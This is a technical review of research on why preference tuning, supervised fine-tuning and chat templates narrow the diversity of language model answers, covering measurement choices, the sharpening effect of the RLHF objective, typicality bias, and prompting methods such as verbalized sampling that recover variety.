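All these comparisons count a base model's useless answers as diversity. If a base model answers the sleep question sometimes with advice and sometimes with forum chatter, and tuning removes only the chatter, measured diversity drops sharply even though no useful answers are lost.

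Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this and a second effect together explain most of the drop. The second effect is that tuned models give longer answers, and one long answer can contain what a base model would spread over several. For example, if someone asks five times whether remote work is good for productivity, a base model might say yes three times and no twice, while a tuned model might explain both sides every time. The tuned model's answers are alike, but each reader learns more about the disagreement.

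*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names two kinds of variety in a model's answers. A model is *distributionally pluralistic* if its answers over many samples match the spread of views in some population. It is *Overton-pluralistic* if a single answer covers the whole range of reasonable views.

To test the idea, Lake and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter base and chat versions of Llama 2. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums, such as how to get better at managing time, with five answers to each. They also tested the base model with a prompt containing instructions and three worked examples. GPT-4 rated the answers for helpfulness. The overlap between two answers is the number of word stems they share divided by the number that appear in either.

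| Questions and model | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Overlap between answers | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controversial, base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| Controversial, base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| Controversial, chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| Open-ended, base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| Open-ended, base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| Open-ended, chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |

GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered the information in each base answer. Base answers with a lot of content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained information that the chat model also gave. On the controversial questions, most of the base model's answers took one side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its answers were more consistent from one sample to the next.

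This is good evidence that the chat model suppressed little useful information. It is weaker evidence that diversity had to fall for quality to improve. With three examples in the prompt and no further training, the base model closed about 70% of the helpfulness gap on the controversial questions, while overlap rose only about a third of the way to the chat model's level. On the open-ended questions, it closed 68% of the helpfulness gap, and overlap rose 57% of the way. Most of the improvement was therefore possible with less repetition, although the helpfulness percentages are rough because they come from a five-point scale.

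Length doesn't fully explain the overlap between answers either. Lake and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose answers to the controversial questions were about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's but overlapped more with one another, at 0.45. With answers that short, the overlap doesn't come from each answer covering many views.

The argument from gathering views applies only to requests such as advice and explanations, where a list of ten suggestions can replace ten separate answers. A person who wants a joke or a birthday message will use just one, and it can't include the alternatives. Sorensen and colleagues similarly note that Overton pluralism needs long answers and that short ones may call for a different notion of pluralism. The study of Llama 2 Chat also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the model had been through both SFT and RLHF.

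### Diversity among answers that are good enough

Another way to handle useless answers is to give them no credit. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with a measure called *effective semantic diversity*. The main test uses 108 open-ended programming prompts. Each prompt describes the form of the input, for example a list of groups of four numbers, and lets the model write any function that accepts it. The researchers drew 32 programs per prompt and ran them. A program is valid if it runs without an error and returns something on every test input. Two valid programs are equivalent if they return the same results on every input.

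In its simplest form, the measure is:

effective diversity = number of different valid programs / number of programs drawn

Suppose 8 of a base model's 32 programs run, and all 8 do different things. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If 28 of a tuned model's 32 programs run but do only 14 different things, its score is 14/32, or 0.44. The tuned model scores higher even though half of its working programs are duplicates and none of the base model's are.

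Their actual results have the same shape. Comparing models from the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, at sizes up to 70 billion parameters, Shypula and colleagues found higher effective diversity after preference tuning than after SFT alone. But when they looked only at valid programs, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves *more*. The total rose because many more programs worked. (For most comparisons they used a version based on pairs, which as defined also counts a working and a broken program as different. It is a slightly odd rule, and the check on valid programs alone avoids it.)

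They also tested 100 story premises, where no program can decide whether an answer is valid. A language model judged the quality of each story and the similarity of each pair, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and the diversity of a pair was:

quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity of A and B)

Preference-tuned models again scored higher than SFT models, by 1.54 standard deviations. Without the two quality factors, they scored 2.39 standard deviations lower. Because the formula multiplies quality and difference, a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. For instance, if the quality of two stories rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while the difference between them shrinks from 0.6 to 0.2, effective diversity still rises slightly, from 0.15 to 0.16.

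That makes the measure useful for someone who plans to generate many answers and keep the good ones. It doesn't show that the good answers became more varied, and for programs they became less varied.

### How much of the loss survives among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues separated the diversity lost by removing errors from the rest of the loss, using six tasks where a program can check the answer. They measured the drop in diversity among all answers, then the drop among correct answers only. Dividing the second drop by the first gives the share of the loss that removing errors can't explain.

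On grade-school maths in the Instruct line, the average distance among all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.078 in the final one, a drop of 0.094. Among correct answers it fell from 0.135 to 0.074, a drop of 0.061. So about 65% of the drop remains when incorrect answers are excluded.

The shares that Karouzos and colleagues give in their text differ somewhat from those that follow from their tabulated averages for the final Think and Instruct models:

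| Task | Share given in the text | Share calculated from the averages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (instructions with checkable rules of form) | 83% | 91 to 95% |
| Maths (three sets of problems) | 57 to 64% | 60 to 71% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 38% | 62 to 65% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | under 10% | about 10% |

Only MBPP changes much. Since 38 and 62 add up to 100, the published figure may have swapped the share of the loss due to removing errors with the remaining share. With either set of figures, removing errors explains nearly all of the loss on one task and very little on another. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that those who call the loss harmful and those who call it quality control are both partly right, to a degree that depends on the task.

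The highest and lowest shares, for IFEval and HumanEval, are the least certain results. An answer can pass IFEval by obeying a rule of form, such as a required length or layout, even if it is rambling or wrong. The base model's "correct" answers therefore probably include many bad ones, and the IFEval share is likely to be too high. On HumanEval the base model was right only 18% of the time, and measuring diversity among correct answers takes at least two of them. Its figure therefore comes from the problems it solved most often, where correct solutions may differ little. A comparison of program structure does support the low share for the Instruct line, whose correct HumanEval solutions were as varied in structure as the base model's (0.593 against 0.590). On MBPP the same measure fell from 0.927 to 0.693.

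### Better stories, fewer kinds of story

None of those six tasks resembles a request for a story or a greeting. For open-ended tasks, Karouzos and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini choose the better of a tuned model's answer and the base model's. On story prompts, the final Think and Instruct models each won 97.3% of comparisons, but their stories were 63% less diverse in meaning than the base model's. The effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 to 2.6. The RL-Zero models were about as diverse as the base model and won about half of their comparisons.

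Most of the change in win rate and diversity happened during SFT. After that stage, the Instruct model won 93.1% of comparisons and had 49% less diversity. DPO added about four percentage points to the win rate and removed another nine points of diversity.

These win rates show that this judge clearly prefers the tuned models' stories when it rates them individually. But each comparison involves only two stories, so the judge can't see whether the winning model tells much the same story in its next sample. A base model that wrote a few excellent stories among many poor ones would also lose nearly every comparison, so the win rates can't distinguish a loss of bad stories from a loss of unusual good ones.

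Alpaca gives a clearer answer for ordinary instructions:

| Checkpoint | Win rate against the base model | Change in diversity in meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruct after SFT | 48.7% | −47% |
| Instruct after DPO | 73.9% | −62% |
| Instruct, final | 66.3% | −65% |
| Think after SFT | 84.3% | −56% |
| Think after DPO | 95.2% | −63% |
| RL-Zero with instruction-following rewards | 32.8% | −45% |

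After SFT, the Instruct model had lost almost half of the base model's diversity, and the judge rated its answers no better. The RL-Zero model with instruction-following rewards lost about as much diversity, and its answers got worse. Filtering out bad answers is therefore a poor explanation for either loss. DPO then reduced the Instruct model's diversity by another 15 points but raised its win rate by 25 points, so preference tuning did improve the answers at this stage, if the judge's ratings are a fair guide to what people want.

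### Why the studies seem to disagree

Peeperkorn and colleagues attribute most of the narrowing in stories to DPO, but in Karouzos and colleagues' figures, SFT removes about five times as much diversity as DPO in the Instruct line and about nine times as much in the Think line. Both studies used premises from the same Reddit dataset. One likely reason for the disagreement is the prompt. Peeperkorn and colleagues gave their base models the opening words of a human story, which kept them on task. Without such help, a base model sometimes produces text that isn't a story, and when SFT stops this, the change counts as a loss of diversity. The measures also differ, since recall compares a model's stories with human ones and embedding distance compares them with each other. The studies also tested different generations of OLMo, with different training data.

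The findings on diversity in wording conflict even more clearly. Peeperkorn and colleagues found that tuned models' stories are less diverse in wording than the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues found that, in their Think line, diversity in wording on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity in meaning fell. They conclude that tuned models express the same content in more varied words. Shypula and colleagues also found that wording became more diverse in stories, but it became less diverse in programs.

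Much of the difference between these results may come from how each study measures diversity. Karouzos and colleagues used a version of distinct-n, which drops both when different answers share phrases and when one answer repeats itself. Base models tend to get stuck in loops, and in that study their answers could run to 32,768 tokens. Peeperkorn and colleagues stopped every story at 500 tokens and compared whole stories with one another, so a loop within one story would have mattered less. If loops lowered the base model's score of 0.23, part of the apparent gain in varied wording after tuning is just the disappearance of repetitive text. Raising the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1, which makes loops less likely, lifted its score to 0.36 even with a stricter top-p, which fits this explanation.

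Measures of diversity can disagree even within a single study. On Alpaca, the Think line's diversity in meaning fell by 54%, but its effective number of answers fell only from 2.2 to 2.0, and its diversity in logical content rose from 0.68 to 0.85. The base model's answers may have fallen into a few sharply different groups, perhaps proper answers and near-identical non-answers. That would produce a large average distance in meaning, a small effective number and many answers that entail each other. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) found in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* that SFT and reward-based training affected the diversity of next-token predictions differently from the diversity of finished answers, so measuring one can't replace measuring the other.

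Prompt format also affects diversity. Tuned models normally receive requests inside a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins, whereas base models get plain text. Comparing the two in their usual formats therefore mixes the effect of the template with that of training. Peeperkorn and colleagues separated these effects by also giving the tuned models the plain prompt. The tuned models were still less diverse than the base models, and the template usually reduced diversity further. Sampling temperature matters less. Karouzos and colleagues sampled the base model at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the recommended 1, which lowered its diversity in meaning by 11% on average, so their figures slightly understate the diversity lost through tuning.

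Studies that filter outputs for quality before measuring diversity therefore measure something different from studies that don't. Someone who asks for one story is affected by how good it is and, over months of use, by how often the same plot returns. Someone who generates 32 programs and discards the broken ones cares how many different working programs remain. Shypula and colleagues' results suggest that preference tuning helps the programmer while making the stories more predictable.

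No filter or distance measure shows which answers disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge this about contested questions, where both of their main lines kept only 22% of the base model's diversity. A model could lose that much by dropping either irrelevant text or a minority's point of view. Other research therefore compares models with human populations. Murthy, Ullman and Hu, for example, reported in 2024 that alignment also reduces the diversity of language models' concepts.

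## Why tuning narrows answers

The loss of diversity has two main explanations. The first is that the objective of preference tuning can turn a slight preference among raters into a near-certainty in the model. The second is that the training data and format, chiefly the SFT examples and the chat template, narrow the answers. Both could be right, since diversity falls at more than one stage.

### How a slight preference becomes a large one

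Suppose a model is equally likely to write a warm birthday message or a funny one, and 55% of raters pick the warm one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that split corresponds to a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The exact solution of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the warm message by exp(0.2/β). With β at 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, so the tuned model writes the warm message 88% of the time.

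Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, give the general rule for a choice between two answers. If a share p of raters prefers an answer, then:

new probability ∝ old probability × p^(1/β)

With β at 0.1, the objective raises the raters' shares to the tenth power, and with β at 0.01, to the hundredth. Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose values in this range. If the model starts with even odds, the preferred answer's share after tuning would be:

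| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

If rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, the model reproduces the raters' split only when β is 1. Doubling every reward would have the same effect as halving β.

Slocum and colleagues argue that a tuned model would use one of two synonyms nearly all the time, even though people hardly care which. The table supports this for a β of 0.01, but at 0.1, a 51 to 49 preference only becomes 60 to 40.

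They also point out that sharpening can help. In HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences, raters disagree with one another 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If 20% of raters chose the worse answer by mistake, a model that almost never gives that answer is better than one that gives it 20% of the time. Sharpening is a problem when the disagreement reflects real differences in taste or opinion.

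### What the KL penalty does and doesn't prevent

The KL penalty is meant to prevent this narrowing, but it can still leave some answers with probabilities too small to matter. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, based on a correct proof that if the starting model gives every answer some probability, the optimal tuned model does too. But with raters split 80 to 20 and β at 0.1, the minority's answer would appear about once in a million samples.

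Slocum and colleagues take the opposite view and attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, because a single weight, β, controls both of its effects. The penalty keeps answers plausible under the starting model and also rewards variety. When developers lower β so that the model can move further from its starting point, they also weaken the reward for variety. Calling the penalty the cause is slightly confusing, though, because without it the optimum would be the highest-scoring answer alone.

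Amplification doesn't always narrow a model's answers, either. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the exact solution as a comparison between two answers:

log(new(A)/new(B)) = log(old(A)/old(B)) + (reward(A) − reward(B)) / β

If β is 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely before tuning. But the gap can also favor the rarer answer. If the model starts out writing funny birthday messages 88% of the time and raters prefer warm ones 55 to 45, a β of 0.1 makes the two equally likely. A smaller β would make the warm ones more common. The target therefore depends on the starting model, the rewards and β.

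When a request has many possible answers, tuning will probably narrow them. For example, suppose a model is equally likely at first to write any of 1,000 birthday messages, whose rewards vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Raters would split about 56 to 44 over a typical pair. Tuning with β at 0.1 would reduce the effective number of messages to roughly 135.

All of this assumes that training solves the objective perfectly, but real training usually stops short of that. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model, on requests from WildChat, using a reward model. With two common reinforcement learning algorithms, the average distance in meaning between answers fell by roughly an eighth, from 0.220 to about 0.19. Diversity in wording rose, and the number of different kinds of answer hardly changed. Diversity in meaning therefore fell, as predicted, but by far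 less than the near-total collapse that the formula gives for a small β.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

If equally good answers earned equal rewards, the exact solution would leave their proportions unchanged. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they don't earn equal rewards, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call this *typicality bias*. To measure how typical a text is, they use the probability that a base model gives it, and they write the reward as:

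reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

Here α is the strength of the bias. In the exact solution, the typicality part of the factor exp(reward / β) is exp((α/β) × log(base probability)), which equals the base probability raised to the power α/β. If tuning starts from the base model, the starting probability supplies one more power:

new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

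The last factor is the same for equally good answers, so it cancels. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3. The cubes of the shares are 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008, and dividing each by their total gives the tuned model's shares, about 78, 17 and 5 percent. The effective number of jokes drops from 2.8 to 1.9. Sampling whole jokes from the base model at a temperature of one third would have the same effect.

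Zhang and colleagues estimated α on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and tested whether the answer with the higher average log probability per token was also rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher when the difference in typicality was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

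They also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62% of the time, depending on the dataset and the base model. This check is weaker because most of these datasets have no separate ratings of correctness. GPT-4 judged the answers in one of the four, UltraFeedback, so those results aren't direct evidence of human taste.

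The HelpSteer result is decent evidence that raters favor typical text, but equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. If clearer answers are also more probable, α partly measures quality.

The size of γ is much less certain than the existence of the bias. Zhang and colleagues fitted α = 0.57 to the average log probability *per token*, but the formula uses the log probability of the *whole answer*, so α has to be divided by the answer's length. With β = 0.1, γ is then only about 1.03 for a 200-token answer and 2.1 for a five-token answer, compared with 6.7 if α is not divided. An exponent of 1.03 still has some effect, because the probabilities of long answers can differ by many orders of magnitude, but a far smaller one than 6.7 would have. The derivation also assumes that tuning starts from the base model, when it normally starts from the SFT model.

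### What DPO does to rejected answers

DPO can affect diversity in another way, because its objective depends only on how much the preferred answer gains relative to the rejected one. Training can therefore succeed by making the rejected answer less likely, even if the preferred one also becomes less likely. If the preferred answer's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to a hundredth of its old value, the preferred answer has still gained by a factor of 50 relative to the rejected one.

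Preference tuning sometimes makes the preferred answer less probable even when training is going well by its own measure. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports large drops in the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, on test data as well as training data. It names the similarity between the two answers in a pair as an important cause. A network can hardly make one text less probable without affecting another with nearly the same meaning.

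*Unintentional Unalignment* distinguishes benign cases, where the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, from catastrophic ones, where it goes to much worse answers, such as ones with the opposite meaning. Neither case necessarily reduces diversity, since the probability could spread over many alternatives.

Preference tuning may favor answers that are already common. In a simplified model, each answer has its own adjustable score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A training step against one answer raises each other answer's score in proportion to that answer's current probability. If three jokes have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, one large step against the third changes the shares to about 62, 31 and 7 percent. The first joke gains far more than the second, although no rater compared those two. This is a tendency at most, because real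 networks share parameters between answers and DPO also pushes the preferred answer up.

### The model that janus blamed on RLHF

None of these mechanisms explains narrowing that occurs before preference tuning. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, about 70% of the diversity lost by the end of DPO had already been lost by the end of SFT.

It can be easy to blame the wrong training stage for narrow answers. In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published "Mysteries of mode collapse" on the forum LessWrong. The post described how OpenAI's model text-davinci-002 repeatedly gave much the same answer to questions with many possible answers, while the base model's answers varied. It attributed this to RLHF. Janus added a correction after it turned out that OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on that model, not RLHF. The training data were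 human-written demonstrations and model outputs that raters had given top marks.

Human judgments may still have contributed, because keeping only top-rated outputs is a way of training on ratings. But the narrowing didn't require a reward model or reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless cite the post as one source for the claim that methods like RLHF can cause mode collapse.

### Whose answers the model imitates

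A model that perfectly learned its SFT examples would be exactly as varied as they are. Developers often use other language models to write these examples, and if those models are few and already repetitive, the new model learns to be repetitive too. The Olmo 3 results fit this account: diversity fell most after SFT on the output of two models and partly recovered with a broader mix. But the two sets of examples also differed in other ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of the number of source models.

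The best evidence that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) has no built-in tendency to narrow or widen answers comes from *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (September 2026). Skobelev, Fithian and Han measured the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match, and divided it by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model repeats itself as often as people repeat one another, and a ratio of 2 means twice as often.

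The researchers fine-tuned four small chat models on real answers to three large opinion surveys. Three of the models started out too repetitive, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, the median for every model on every survey stayed within 10% of 1. The researchers then repeated the test with human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar two programs were in structure. Two of the models were initially more varied than people and two were less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four toward the human level.

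Fine-tuning on a small dataset can make answers more repetitive, though. The one model that started near the human level on the surveys rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one of them early in fine-tuning, then recovered. Part of the reason is that errors in learning tend to add repetition. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, and a model trained on a small sample learns a 60 to 40 split, with the favored answer depending on the sample. Averaged over many samples, the split is still even, but two answers from any one such model match 52% of the time instead of 50%. Skobelev and colleagues show that the model's initial tendencies can either add to this effect or outweigh it.

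These experiments used survey options and code, and a model that repeats answers as often as people do may still give different answers from theirs. The results show that a chat model's narrowness can be reversed, at least on tasks where developers have thousands of human answers, but they don't show what caused it.

### The chat template

The prompt format can affect how varied a model's answers are, even when the trained network stays the same. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with the usual chat template and as bare instructions. The nine tasks included explanations, stories and recommendations. The bare instructions produced more varied answers in 41 of the 45 comparisons. For one set of short stories, the average distance in meaning between Llama 3 8B's continuations was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

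One of the five models, a version of Tülu 3 8B, had been through SFT but not preference tuning. Its story continuations also became more varied without the template, and the distance on the same set rose from 0.39 to 0.56. The effect therefore doesn't require preference tuning. Plain-text labels for the user and the assistant also reduced diversity in the models tested, so the special template markers aren't the whole cause.

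Removing the template from a model that learned to answer inside it also makes the answers worse. In a separate test with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 39% to 24%. So some of the extra variety probably comes from poor answers, as it does with base models.

Yun and colleagues ran a better test by training the Llama model again on the same examples without any template. Given bare instructions, this version produced more varied answers than the version trained and prompted with the template. The distance between its stories on one task was 0.53 instead of 0.42, and between its explanations 0.59 instead of 0.46. Its maths accuracy was slightly higher, at 44%. The template therefore causes some narrowing that better answers can't explain. However, variety increased only slightly on two other story tasks, and book recommendations became less varied.

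A template does not narrow answers before training. During training, the model learns to associate the template with a certain way of answering, which could include habits from preference tuning. Testing the template on a fully tuned model therefore can't separate the template's effect from the effect of preference tuning.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

To show that the objective itself narrows answers, an experiment has to change only the objective. The cleanest example doesn't involve language. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to move around a grid with four equally rewarding regions. With standard reinforcement learning, the program ended up mostly in one region, despite a bonus for exploring. When the researchers divided the reward for each outcome by how often that outcome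 had occurred, the program visited all four. The training used no example answers or template, so these can't have caused the narrowing.

Sinha and colleagues explain the narrowing by arguing that training strengthens an answer in proportion to how often the model already gives it. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and all its other answers are wrong. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.4, and each correct answer beats it by 0.6. Multiplying this advantage by each answer's share gives a training signal of 0.18 for the common answer and 0.06 for the rare one, so the gap between them widens. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but that goes too far when the correct answers earn exactly the same reward. Once the wrong answers are gone, both correct answers earn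 the average reward, and the training signal disappears.

GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in a language model. They rewarded Qwen2.5-3B equally for answering "1" or "2". In all but one of the ordinary training runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it had favored from the start. The exact solution to the training objective would have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extreme, training narrowed the answers more than the exact solution would have. Stopping short of the optimum therefore doesn't guarantee more varied answers.

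Slocum and colleagues tested preference tuning itself by comparing ordinary DPO with a version that weights variety separately, using the same starting model and HH-RLHF preferences. In two-sentence stories about a doctor, the ordinary version often gave the doctor the same name, and raising the weight on variety made the stories more diverse. This shows that the objective can control diversity. It is weaker evidence that the objective caused the original loss of diversity, because the extra weight flattens the model's whole distribution and so also reduces any narrowness left over from SFT.

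Typicality bias still lacks a test of this kind. Zhang and colleagues showed that the bias exists in preference data and worked out its expected effect, but they left correcting the reward models to future work. A direct test would be to tune the same SFT model twice, once with the usual rewards and once with the typicality part subtracted. If the second model's answers stayed clearly more varied at the same quality, the bias would account for the difference. Repeating both runs from SFT models trained on one teacher's answers and on many people's answers, with and without a chat template, would show how much each factor contributes.

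## What a tuned model can still produce when asked

A person who asks a chatbot for a joke once a week may get the same one almost every time. The model may still produce many others if asked for a joke about plumbers or for ten jokes at once. A model's *default behavior* is what it does when the prompt doesn't ask for variety or for a particular style or perspective. Its *steerability* is how well it adopts a different style or perspective when asked. Most of the before-and-after comparisons concern default behavior, so they don't show how much variety a tuned model could still produce if asked.

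Dierking and colleagues give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until the user says they are vegan. The user can override a narrow default like this with one sentence. If the model kept suggesting chicken after that, the user could do little, and the developers would have to retrain it.

### Asking for several answers at once

Alongside their account of typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues proposed *verbalized sampling*, which gets more varied answers from a model by changing only the prompt. The user asks for five answers, sampled at random from the full range of possible answers, with a probability for each. The model writes these probabilities in its answer, and they are separate from the ones the software uses to pick tokens. A stricter version allows only answers with a stated probability below a threshold such as 0.10, and lowering the threshold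 increases variety. A user who wants a single answer, such as one joke, then picks one of the five at random, either with equal chances or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

The reasoning is that a model's most likely response depends on the request. When a user asks for one joke, the most likely response is the joke the model produces most often. When a user asks for a distribution of jokes, it is a varied set, which may resemble the mix the base model learned.

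Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on poems, stories and jokes, with models that included GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They collected 30 answers per prompt, five at a time, and the answers were 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as those from direct requests. For example, three direct answers to the story opening "Without a goodbye" all had a woman named Elara vanish and leave her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's farewell email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing at the turntables.

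People also rated how different pairs of answers were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list produced nearly all of the gain. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems and stories.

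Verbalized sampling also recovered some of the variety that default answers lost during tuning. For poems from the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 after DPO, direct requests gave 24% of the base model's diversity, and verbalized sampling gave 67%. But average distances between answers don't measure the size of a model's repertoire. If a model had only five jokes and listed all five every time, 83% of the pairs among 30 answers would still be two different jokes.

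Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, give some reason to doubt that the probabilities help. They compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every possible answer. Their measure, *diversity coverage*, adds up the quality scores of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest total that the same number of answers could reach. They tested two models on questions with a fixed set of right answers, such as naming a country in North America, and on open-ended requests. They also tried putting the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. These are the percentages for 50 answers:

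| Instruction | Llama 8B, fixed set | GPT-4o, fixed set | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List all answers | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| List all, with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| List all, in system prompt | 72.0 | 68.1 | 8.9 | 7.3 |
| List all, with probabilities, in system prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Mentioning probabilities in the plain request lowered coverage in three of the four columns. Mentioning them in the system prompt raised it in one column and made little difference in the others. The instruction's placement and wording usually mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities. Neither model is recent, and Zhang and colleagues found that verbalized sampling increased diversity 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones, so the result may not hold for the strongest models.

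Zhang and colleagues found that plain lists and standard verbalized sampling both reduced the quality of creative writing, though less in larger models. Versions of verbalized sampling that added a reasoning step or spread the lists over several turns improved quality in the larger models.

Liu and colleagues measured how asking for a list of answers affects their quality, using requests from WildChat and a reward model's scores converted to a scale from 1 to 10. With a model picked at random from 18 for each request, 50 separate answers contained about 14 distinct ones and had an average quality of 4.9. Asking for a list raised the number of distinct answers to 28 and lowered the average quality to 3.7. Answers later in each list also scored lower. Listed answers tend to be much shorter, which may explain part of the drop. A person who wants one good answer is probably better off asking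 for a single answer than for a list.

Asking a tuned model for several answers restores only some of the base model's variety. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write stories beginning "Once upon a time". A judge model labeled features such as the location, the genre and the main character's name. Asking the tuned models for several stories in one conversation made these features more varied, but still less varied than in the base models' stories.

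### Rewording the request

A user can also ask for one answer but word the request differently. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, the reanalysis of the Hivemind results, tested this on metaphors about 12 topics from 15 models, with 50 answers for each combination. They chose five rewordings in advance:

- Ask for a "creative" metaphor.
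- Ask for an original, memorable one that avoids clichés.
- Ask for inspiration from an unexpected domain.
- Tell the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery.
- Tell it to consider what most language models would write, then do something else.

All five rewordings increased the diversity of the embeddings. One measure was the *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary. With the poet prompt, it rose from 17 to 29 within a single model and from 44 to 120 across all the models' answers together. Longer answers don't explain this, because the rewording with the largest gain also produced the shortest answers.

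The number of distinct ideas hardly changed by comparison. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant, though twelve topics are too few to rule out a modest increase. The labeling model also failed to assign a single idea to 39 to 45% of the reworded answers, compared with 20% of the originals. The count may therefore leave out the most original metaphors, which the rewording was meant to produce, or the embeddings may overstate the gain because those answers were muddled. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't measure quality, so they can't say whether these rewordings made the answers worse.

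### When training removes the ability

Dierking and colleagues tested whether training can destroy a model's steerability as well as narrow its default answers. They used CDEval, a set of questions based on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of cultural difference, such as individualism versus collectivism. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two reasonable actions, one for each side of a dimension. For example, a question might ask whether to take a job abroad or stay close to one's parents.

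For each dimension, they trained one copy of a model toward each side, which makes 12 runs per model and method. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama 3.1. They kept all questions about work and family out of training, along with a third of the questions on every other subject, and used these for three tests:

- *Default:* The model sees only the question and the two actions.
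- *Steering:* The prompt also describes one side as a principle and tells the model to follow it. A question counts as a success only if the model follows both sides when told to.
- *Recognition:* The prompt gives the same description but asks which action expresses it. Again, the model has to be right for both sides.

The SFT models chose the trained side by default on nearly all the held-out questions early in the first pass through the training data. Steerability was high at first and fell as training continued, even on work and family questions. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker KL penalty reduced steerability more after the same number of steps. Steerability fell later when the models answered in their own words. Some models could still argue for the other side after they had stopped choosing its option, but further training weakened this ability too.

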